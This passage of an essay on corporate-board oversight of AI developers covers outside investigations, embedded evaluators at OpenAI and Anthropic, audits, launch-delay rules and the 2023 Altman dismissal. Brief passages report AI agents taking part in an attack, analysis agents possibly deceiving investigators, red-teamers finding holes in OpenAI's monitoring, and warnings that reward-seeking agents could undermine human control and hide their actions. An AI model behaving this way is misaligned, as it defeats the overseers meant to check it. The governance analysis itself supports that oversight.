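The investigators also had too much material to read by hand in the time available. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. Other agents running on that model had taken part in the attack. The analysis agents made mistakes, including overlooking a large amount of data in one case, and tended to accept the attackers' view of events. The investigators saw no sign of deliberate deception but were not confident that they would have noticed it. Without the agents, the report would have been much less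 detailed. A board that commissions a similar investigation could pay for more people and require a different developer's model to do some of the reading.

Directors most need to know why the early warnings never reached them or, if the warnings did, what they did in response. Neither investigation set out to answer that question. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI said that the SSC would oversee its investigation, so the committee could have added it as an eighth question to the outsiders' list. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes how the company brought in the security firm CrowdStrike to validate key findings, but a security firm that management hires to check an intrusion is unlikely to examine the board's part in it.

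Outsiders have since checked one of the excluded subjects, OpenAI's internal monitoring. In October METR reported that one of its staff and one of Redwood's had spent three weeks attacking the monitoring system and had found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI had rebuilt much of the system after July, and directors could easily have assumed that the rebuilt version worked.

### Embedded evaluators: the promise and the terms

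An evaluator who visits for six days sees what the company presents. An embedded evaluator works inside the company with continuing access to models, staff and records, and so has some chance of noticing things nobody thought to show. In September 2026, Anthropic committed to having embedded evaluators, and Altman matched the commitment, promising "employee-like access".

The two companies then had to write contracts with evaluators. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported, citing two people, that as recently as October 5 both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. They feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals, which is reasonable because the same few organizations work for several developers. But facts about how a company trains a model can be both a trade secret and the best evidence of the model's risks.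 Anthropic told Reuters that the sources' account did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports.

Anthropic announced its terms with METR on October 15. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that six METR staff have desks, company equipment and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk evaluators. Anthropic encourages employees to talk to them as they would to a colleague. Anthropic can demand redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance and has no veto, and METR can say publicly if it thinks the redactions are excessive. When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve what METR published, as METR (2026) disclosed.

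OpenAI named four assessors on November 16 in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| Evaluator | Host | Subject | Time | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risk, incidents and company practices | Continuing | No customer data, legal advice or, normally, model architecture |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models could covertly work against the company | Four months, six people | Mostly pre-approved staff contacts |
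| Transluce | OpenAI | Quality and coverage of alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more intended in 2027 | Cannot publish results on internal-only models |
| METR | OpenAI | Misbehavior in the largest reinforcement learning run | No public end date | A single run |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | No public end date | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

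None of OpenAI's four assessors has access to the company's internal Slack, where employees say what they think of a test. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, criticized this in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no standards yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to other employees. Mowshowitz calls the arrangements worthwhile but nothing like employee access, and points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices.

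Apollo's contract with OpenAI allows Apollo to publish something important it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report that OpenAI declined. OpenAI can also remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable.

Directors already owe the company confidentiality, so trade secrets that justify withholding information from the public don't justify withholding it from them. The committee responsible for safety should get every embedded evaluator's report without redactions, directly from the evaluator and on the same day as management. The evaluator should also give the committee a list of every interview, document and confirmation that management refused. That list may be more useful to directors than the findings, because it shows them where to look next.

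### Government institutes

UK AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, take no money from the companies they test. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* says the company was among the first developers to sign voluntary agreements with both. Because the agreements are voluntary, these institutes, too, depend on the developer for access. UK AISI also ran out of time on parts of its Astra work. Each institute answers to a government that may want its national AI industry to grow. The institutes can still offer expertise that few private evaluators have, such as knowledge of what real attackers do. Directors can ask to speak to the testers directly rather than reading management's summary of their results.

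### What laws and pledges require

So far, developers have given outsiders access voluntarily. Illinois will require one type of outside review under SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026. From January 1, 2028, frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must commission independent compliance audits and publish summaries, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). A developer with weak rules could still pass such an audit. Because the developer commissions the audit, a board that wants it to be independent should have its own committee commission it.

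The 2025 texts of two California bills deal with AI auditors. SB 813 would let the state approve private bodies to certify developers that volunteer, and would give certified developers some protection in lawsuits. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enroll with a state agency, which would set up the register by January 1, 2027, and take reports of auditors' misconduct. Neither bill would require a developer to hire an auditor.

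Executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the voluntary White House Accord on September 29, 2026. They pledged to monitor what their systems can do and whether they follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). The Accord also covers internal controls and a board committee, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). ITPro reports that OpenAI has already cited its four assessors as support for its commitments under the Accord. This suggests that a company can count a fairly narrow engagement toward the pledge.

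None of these texts settles how much an auditor must see. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but doesn't define it. AVERI, an institute that develops methods for auditing AI, has proposed four levels of assurance, and a board could write one of them into an audit contract instead of waiting for a regulator to choose.

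### What a specialist director adds

Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's nonprofit board and the SSC in September 2026, can interpret this evidence himself. He helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method for training chatbots to give answers people prefer. He later founded the Alignment Research Center, which studies whether models might endanger the people who build them.

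In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), Christiano puts the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He stresses that these are subjective beliefs, and he doesn't think the industry, including OpenAI, is on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Other directors can disagree with his figures, but once one director has written down a number, an executive who calls the risk "very low" can expect the board to ask for a number too.

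Christiano can also catch problems that a generalist would miss. He warns that training agents to collect as much reward as possible could lead them to undermine human control and hide their actions. A director who knows this would ask whether monitors were running on a hacking test before approving it, and would recognize evasive answers.

But he can't replace the other channels. As a part-time director, he depends on what reaches the committee. His expertise is in alignment, not viruses, power contracts or employment law. The other directors may also defer to him and adopt his mistakes. And the field is small. METR, which now evaluates OpenAI, began as a project of the center that Christiano founded. This doesn't discredit either of them, but the board should record such ties and have another director handle METR's contract.

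Christiano writes that his joining is neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's practices, and that the world should judge all AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". By that standard, his presence on the committee means little until it leads to something others can check, such as a recorded vote, a delayed launch or a published list of what evaluators asked for and didn't get. Kolter, the committee's chair, had not commented publicly on the summer's incidents when Christiano joined, according to 凤凰网.

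### "The evaluators need the companies"

Outside evaluators depend on developers for access and often for money, which gives them a reason to be lenient. Wijk and colleagues write that they knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting anyone in after the next incident, and that this influenced their judgment calls in drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions.

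Financial dependence is easier to see. METR's *Featured Research* page lists Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI among the companies that have given it access and tokens, but METR takes no payment for its assessments. Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays for the work and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, which shows how close these relationships can get, but Goodfire turned the idea down.

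An evaluator that depends on a developer for access can publish an unwelcome finding and keep that access. In May 2026 METR wrote of Anthropic's case on automated research, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." Five months later Anthropic gave METR six desks. One developer's response is weak evidence of how others would respond, and Anthropic could change its mind.

For decades, company auditors worked for the executives whose accounts they checked. Sarbanes-Oxley made the board's audit committee responsible for hiring auditors, setting their pay and overseeing them, although the company still pays them. A safety committee can copy this by signing evaluators' contracts itself, for a fixed term of two or three years, and allowing early termination only by a recorded vote of directors. Management would still control access to offices and systems, so the contract should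 also say how quickly the committee must be told when an evaluator's request is blocked.

### "Directors will drown in paper"

The two reports on Hugging Face came to 128 pages, and the investigators' AI agents had produced well over a thousand more. Embedded evaluators also have too much to read. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people given an employee's access also get as many documents as an employee, and will spend most of their time keeping up. He notes that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners. A director with another job would be even less able to read everything.

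Adding channels also brings diminishing returns. If each channel has a 30% chance of catching a problem that management missed, and their errors are independent, three channels have a 66% chance of catching it and six have an 88% chance, so doubling the number of channels adds 22 percentage points. A board gains more from a few channels with different sources, such as an auditor who reads records, an evaluator who tests models and employees who talk to directors, than from four evaluators who all receive the same material.

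Someone still has to read the evidence from these channels. A small office that works only for the safety committee could do this and send directors two pages a month on where the evidence conflicts, which requests management refused, and which warnings have had no reply. Five people at $1 million each would cost $5 million a year, a trivial sum for OpenAI or Anthropic. Not For Private Gain found that OpenAI's nonprofit had hired people for grantmaking and general operations but, as far as the public knows, not for this work.

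## What should a board do when it cannot settle an assertion in time?

Directors will often have to vote before the evidence is complete. For example, management may have scheduled a launch for Thursday when the outside tester wants another two weeks and the auditor is only halfway through the sample. If directors think they can only vote yes or no, most will vote yes, because voting no would seem like accusing the chief executive of something they can't prove. They have six other options, which suit different kinds of doubt.

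| Option | Doubt it suits | How it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Approve a limited release | Whether the model causes harm that appears quickly and can be undone | The first customers behave better than later ones |
| Approve with dated conditions | Whether management will close a known gap soon after launch | The date passes and nobody acts |
| Require a further test | A single fact that would change votes | A divided board keeps ordering tests to avoid deciding |
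| Delay by default | Whether evidence that everyone agreed to wait for would have been good or bad | Management supplies something that only resembles the evidence |
| Record dissent | A judgment on which directors still disagree after seeing the evidence | The dissenter stops asking questions |
| Replace the executive | Whether to believe the person | Nobody yet knows whether the model is safe |

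A limited release is itself a test, but only for common faults. If a fault appears once in 10,000 sessions, 30,000 sessions give the company about a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. For a fault that appears once in 10 million sessions, the same chance would require 30 million sessions, which is too many for a limited release. Companies also tend to pick early customers they trust, who won't try to misuse the model, so a month without incidents is weak evidence that the safeguards would stop a criminal.

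Companies tend to fall behind on the conditions of an approval once the product is on sale. US drug regulators can approve a promising medicine early if its maker agrees to run a further trial to confirm the benefit. In 2022 the inspector general of the US health department found that 104 of 278 such approvals still had unfinished trials, and about a third of the 104 had a trial past its planned completion date.

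Nuclear regulators attach an automatic consequence to a missed deadline. A US reactor's operators typically have 72 hours to repair a failed emergency generator, and if they don't, they must shut the reactor down. Nobody has to call a meeting or accuse anyone. An AI company's board could similarly approve a model on condition that outsiders attack its safeguards by March 1. At the same meeting, it could resolve that if the outsiders haven't done so by then, access shrinks to a few trusted customers on March 2.

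### Why the default has to come first

On the evening before the space shuttle Challenger's last launch in January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, advised against launching. The coldest previous launch had been at 53°F, and the forecast was far colder. NASA managers challenged the advice. After a private discussion, Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers and approved the launch. All seven astronauts died. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, told the investigating commission that they had been expected to prove the launch unsafe, whereas at earlier reviews they had to prove it safe. They didn't have enough data to prove either, so the decision depended on which one they were asked to prove.

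A company with no rule for unsettled assertions usually launches on schedule. A director who proposes a delay in launch week is asking colleagues to disappoint customers and embarrass an executive. A rule is much easier to agree on six months earlier, when nobody knows which model or executive it will affect.

A usable rule specifies the evidence required, the deadline and who can make an exception. For example, if the outside tester's report has not reached the safety committee five working days before launch, the launch moves back a week, and keeps moving back until the report arrives or a majority of the committee votes, on the record, to go ahead without it. The directors can then delay a launch without having to show that the model is dangerous, or even that they suspect it is.

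Delay is sometimes the riskier choice. If engineers have a fix for a fault that attackers are already exploiting, waiting for a full set of tests leaves customers exposed. The board can let management ship such fixes at once and report within a day. A model already in use whose safety evidence has turned out to be wrong is a harder case, because it keeps running if the board does nothing. The rule for that model should limit how long it may stay on sale while the company repeats the test.

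### The dismissal of Sam Altman

In November 2023 OpenAI's directors took the most drastic of these options and replaced Altman. They doubted whether they could believe him, and replacing him at least addressed that, but they had checked few of the facts behind their doubt.

The directors had collected plenty of material. Three independent directors, Toner, McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, had discussed Altman with Sutskever, a fellow director. One or all of them asked him for supporting screenshots, according to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* of October 2025. He sent them a 52-page memo whose first page accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. The directors also had their own grievances, including the disputed Deployment Safety Board approvals. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*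 reports that they had also been surprised to learn that Altman personally owned OpenAI's $175 million startup fund. Altman said he didn't benefit from it.

Sutskever had verified little of what Murati told him. He had not asked Kwon about the safety review, and he did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through it. Nor had he asked Brad Lightcap, another executive, about a story attributed to Lightcap about why Altman had left an earlier job. When OpenAI's lawyer asked why he hadn't spoken to the people he named, he answered, "It didn't occur to me." The memo suggested some people the directors might talk to, but Sutskever didn't know whether the directors had talked to them. He now thinks secondhand knowledge is useful mainly as a reason to investigate further.

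On November 17 the board announced that Altman was leaving because he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". OpenAI (2023) attributed the decision to a "deliberative review process" but gave no example of anything he had said. Murati, whom the directors had just made interim chief executive, and other executives told the board that the executive team would quit unless the directors explained themselves or resigned within 30 minutes. According to Piedmont Exedra, McCauley testified that she and other directors heard that Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman were phoning employees to tell them about an "evil coup". If so, staff were hearing a vivid story from Altman and Brockman while the board had given them only a vague phrase.

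Nearly all of OpenAI's 800 employees signed a letter calling for the board to resign and Altman to return, according to Good Morning America. Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion, announced that it had hired Altman and Brockman. Sutskever had expected employees not to feel strongly either way. He signed the letter too, and later testified that he did so to try to save the company. By his account, the directors also discussed a merger over the weekend in which Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership, but the talks ended almost at once. Altman returned four days after his dismissal, and Toner and McCauley left the board.

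Toner said that a company lawyer had also tried to pressure her with an "intimidation" tactic (Robison, 2023, *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced*). Directors who may have to dismiss a chief executive need their own lawyer before they start the process.

### What WilmerHale found, and what directors later swore to

Two new directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, oversaw a review of these events. OpenAI (2023) said the directors interviewed several leading law firms before choosing WilmerHale. The firm conducted dozens of interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of the findings, which partly supported each side.

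WilmerHale concluded that the November announcement accurately described the board's decision and its reasons. It found that the board dismissed Altman because it had lost trust in him, not because of concerns about product safety or finances. The directors believed that removing him would ease internal management problems and did not expect it to destabilize the company. They acted quickly, without warning key stakeholders, making a full inquiry or letting Altman answer their concerns. WilmerHale concluded that dismissing him was within the board's "broad discretion", but that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

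That last finding clears Altman of less than it seems to, because a board may dismiss a chief executive even when it doesn't have to. The summary also doesn't settle whether he misled the directors. It describes a breakdown in trust without listing the statements that caused it or saying which were false. Taylor and Summers had joined the board as part of the deal that brought Altman back, so they owed their seats to the outcome of the dispute they were reviewing. Sutskever testified that he knew of no reason to doubt their independence.

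In 2026 the jury in Musk's lawsuit heard more from the former directors. Ortutay and O'Brien reported that Toner testified there had been "no one single cause" but a pattern involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. McCauley described "buckets of concerns", including lies, resistance to oversight and complaints from senior leaders. She also described a culture in which others were copying the dishonesty. Altman denied all this. According to California Insider, he testified, "I was not trying to deceive the board," and said he felt bad about the misunderstandings.

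The jury in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI took about two hours to find that he had sued too late, and did not rule on the merits (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). Bloomberg Law reports that the case is heading to appeal.

### Would a record of tested assertions have helped?

From 2022, OpenAI's directors could have kept a simple log of what management told them, when, who checked it and what they found. One entry might have read, "December 2022. Management said three GPT-4 enhancements had been approved. The secretary asked for the approvals and found one." A dozen such entries would have shown a pattern without relying on anyone's impression of Altman's character.

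The log would have helped most with the failures that WilmerHale identified. The directors could have put each entry to Altman and recorded his answer. He might have explained some of them, and the log would have been just as useful if his answers had cleared him on half the points. Sutskever kept the memo from Altman because he feared that Altman would find a way to make the discussions "disappear". A log that covers every executive's assertions from the start doesn't single anyone out, so it doesn't have to be secret.

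It could also have led to a milder response than dismissal. After the second or third wrong answer, the directors could have required Altman to put safety approvals in writing with the documents attached. They might have kept a chief executive they could work with if he had complied, and a refusal would have given them a specific reason for firing him. They could have given that reason to Murati, who pressed them for a fuller justification even though she had supplied much of the evidence.

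But a log covers only what executives say. Toner said in May 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). As with Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India, the directors had no statement to check. Besides a log, they would have needed a list of events that management must report, with product launches near the top.

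Better evidence would not necessarily have won over the staff either. Many employees admired Altman, and many were expecting to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion. That deal might have collapsed without him. Microsoft could also offer jobs to anyone who left. Even with a good log, the directors could still have lost, though they might have lost more slowly or negotiated better terms.

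### The case against directors who check

Directors who test management's assertions can choose what to check and leave management to decide how to fix what they find. This keeps them from later judging their own work, as a director who designed a safeguard would. Some executives and directors think a board shouldn't test assertions at all, partly because they worry that directors who start checking will end up managing the company. Delaware law doesn't forbid that, since it places a company's business under the management or direction of its board.

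The oil company BP has tried this division. After an explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 workers in 2005, a panel led by former secretary of state James Baker recommended that BP's board engage an independent monitor for at least five years. The monitor reported to the directors on safety at BP's five US refineries, while managers continued to run them. In 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 people. The monitor couldn't have caught the danger because drilling was outside its remit.

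Checks also take time, and a competitor may not be doing them. A board should therefore test only a few assertions thoroughly, and use a calculation like the earlier one to decide whether a delay is justified. Over several years, though, scrutiny need not make a company slower. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, US nuclear operators set up an institute that sends outside teams to inspect each plant roughly every two years. American reactors produced about 56% of their maximum possible output in 1980 and about 90% by the early 2000s. Better maintenance and longer intervals between refuelings explain much of the gain, so the inspections can't account for all of it, but they evidently didn't prevent it.

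Executives who expect a cross-examination may tell the board less, and I find this third objection harder to dismiss. But OpenAI's old board shows that light scrutiny doesn't guarantee openness. Toner said she was "used to the board not being ... informed about things", Daily Journal reported. Shivon Zilis, another former director, testified that the board had "voiced extreme concern" about the lack of communication before ChatGPT's release, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Delaware law gives directors two tools for getting information. A director can go to court to inspect company records relevant to a director's role, and in a 2023 case about McDonald's, the Court of Chancery held that officers have a duty to report warning signs upward.

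Those tools work only when directors already suspect something. To hear about problems earlier, they have to make it safe to report them. Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential reporting system for American aviation, which has collected more than two million reports. A pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation to it usually avoids a penalty. A board can likewise promise not to punish an executive for reporting bad news early, and treat concealment as grounds for dismissal. Staff will judge the promise by what happens to people who speak up.

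Every test creates a document that a future plaintiff could use, as lawyers may warn directors, and the most damaging document is one showing that directors saw a warning and did nothing. But having no records is dangerous too. In the Blue Bell and Boeing cases, the courts let shareholders' lawsuits proceed partly because board minutes contained so little about safety. In 2025, Delaware limited shareholders' access mostly to formal records such as minutes and board papers, but a court can order a company that lacks these to produce the nearest equivalent.

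Trying to keep a warning secret also works badly. Sutskever sent his memo by disappearing email because he was worried about leaks, but Musk's lawyer still questioned him about it as Exhibit 19. A company lawyer can keep some legal advice confidential, but not the underlying facts. The board should therefore record what it did about each failed test, with a name and a date, so that a plaintiff who finds the warning also finds the response.

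### When others can replace the directors

A board can keep refusing management only while its members keep their seats. In most Delaware companies, whoever holds a majority of the votes can remove directors without giving a reason. Zuckerberg holds that majority at Meta. At Anthropic, the trust and the founders each choose some of the directors, and at OpenAI, the nonprofit's board controls the corporation's board.

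Until they lose their seats, though, directors must use their own judgment, and a controlling shareholder can't order them to approve a release. Courts also restrain shareholders who use their votes to obstruct a board's work. In 2004 Conrad Black, who controlled the newspaper company Hollinger International, had its bylaws changed to weaken the board and abolish a committee that was considering alternatives to his own deal. The Delaware Court of Chancery struck down the changes. But a shareholder who openly replaces the whole board because it is too cautious would be much harder to stop in court.

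OpenAI's directors had no controlling shareholder in 2023, yet they lost to employees and an investor who had no votes over the nonprofit's board but could take away its staff. At the trial, Musk's lawyer pressed Altman about his conditions for returning, which included replacing the board and getting Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, to approve the new one. A board that wants its refusal to hold therefore has to consider who could stop the company from functioning, and explain its default rule to them before using it. Employees who have known for a year that a missing test report delays a launch are less likely to see the delay as a coup.

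The directors can also ask the controlling holders to endorse the rule in advance, or to write it into the company's charter, which is a public document. A determined holder can still install new directors and amend the charter, but this takes time and has to be done publicly.

If the holders override the board anyway, a director can resign and explain why. When a director of a listed company resigns over a disagreement about how the company operates, US securities rules require the company to disclose it within four business days and to file any letter the director wrote about the reasons. These rules now apply to Anthropic, but not yet to OpenAI. A director who named the missing test, the date it was due and the vote to go ahead without it would give investors and regulators something to check, whereas they would learn little from "I had concerns about safety".
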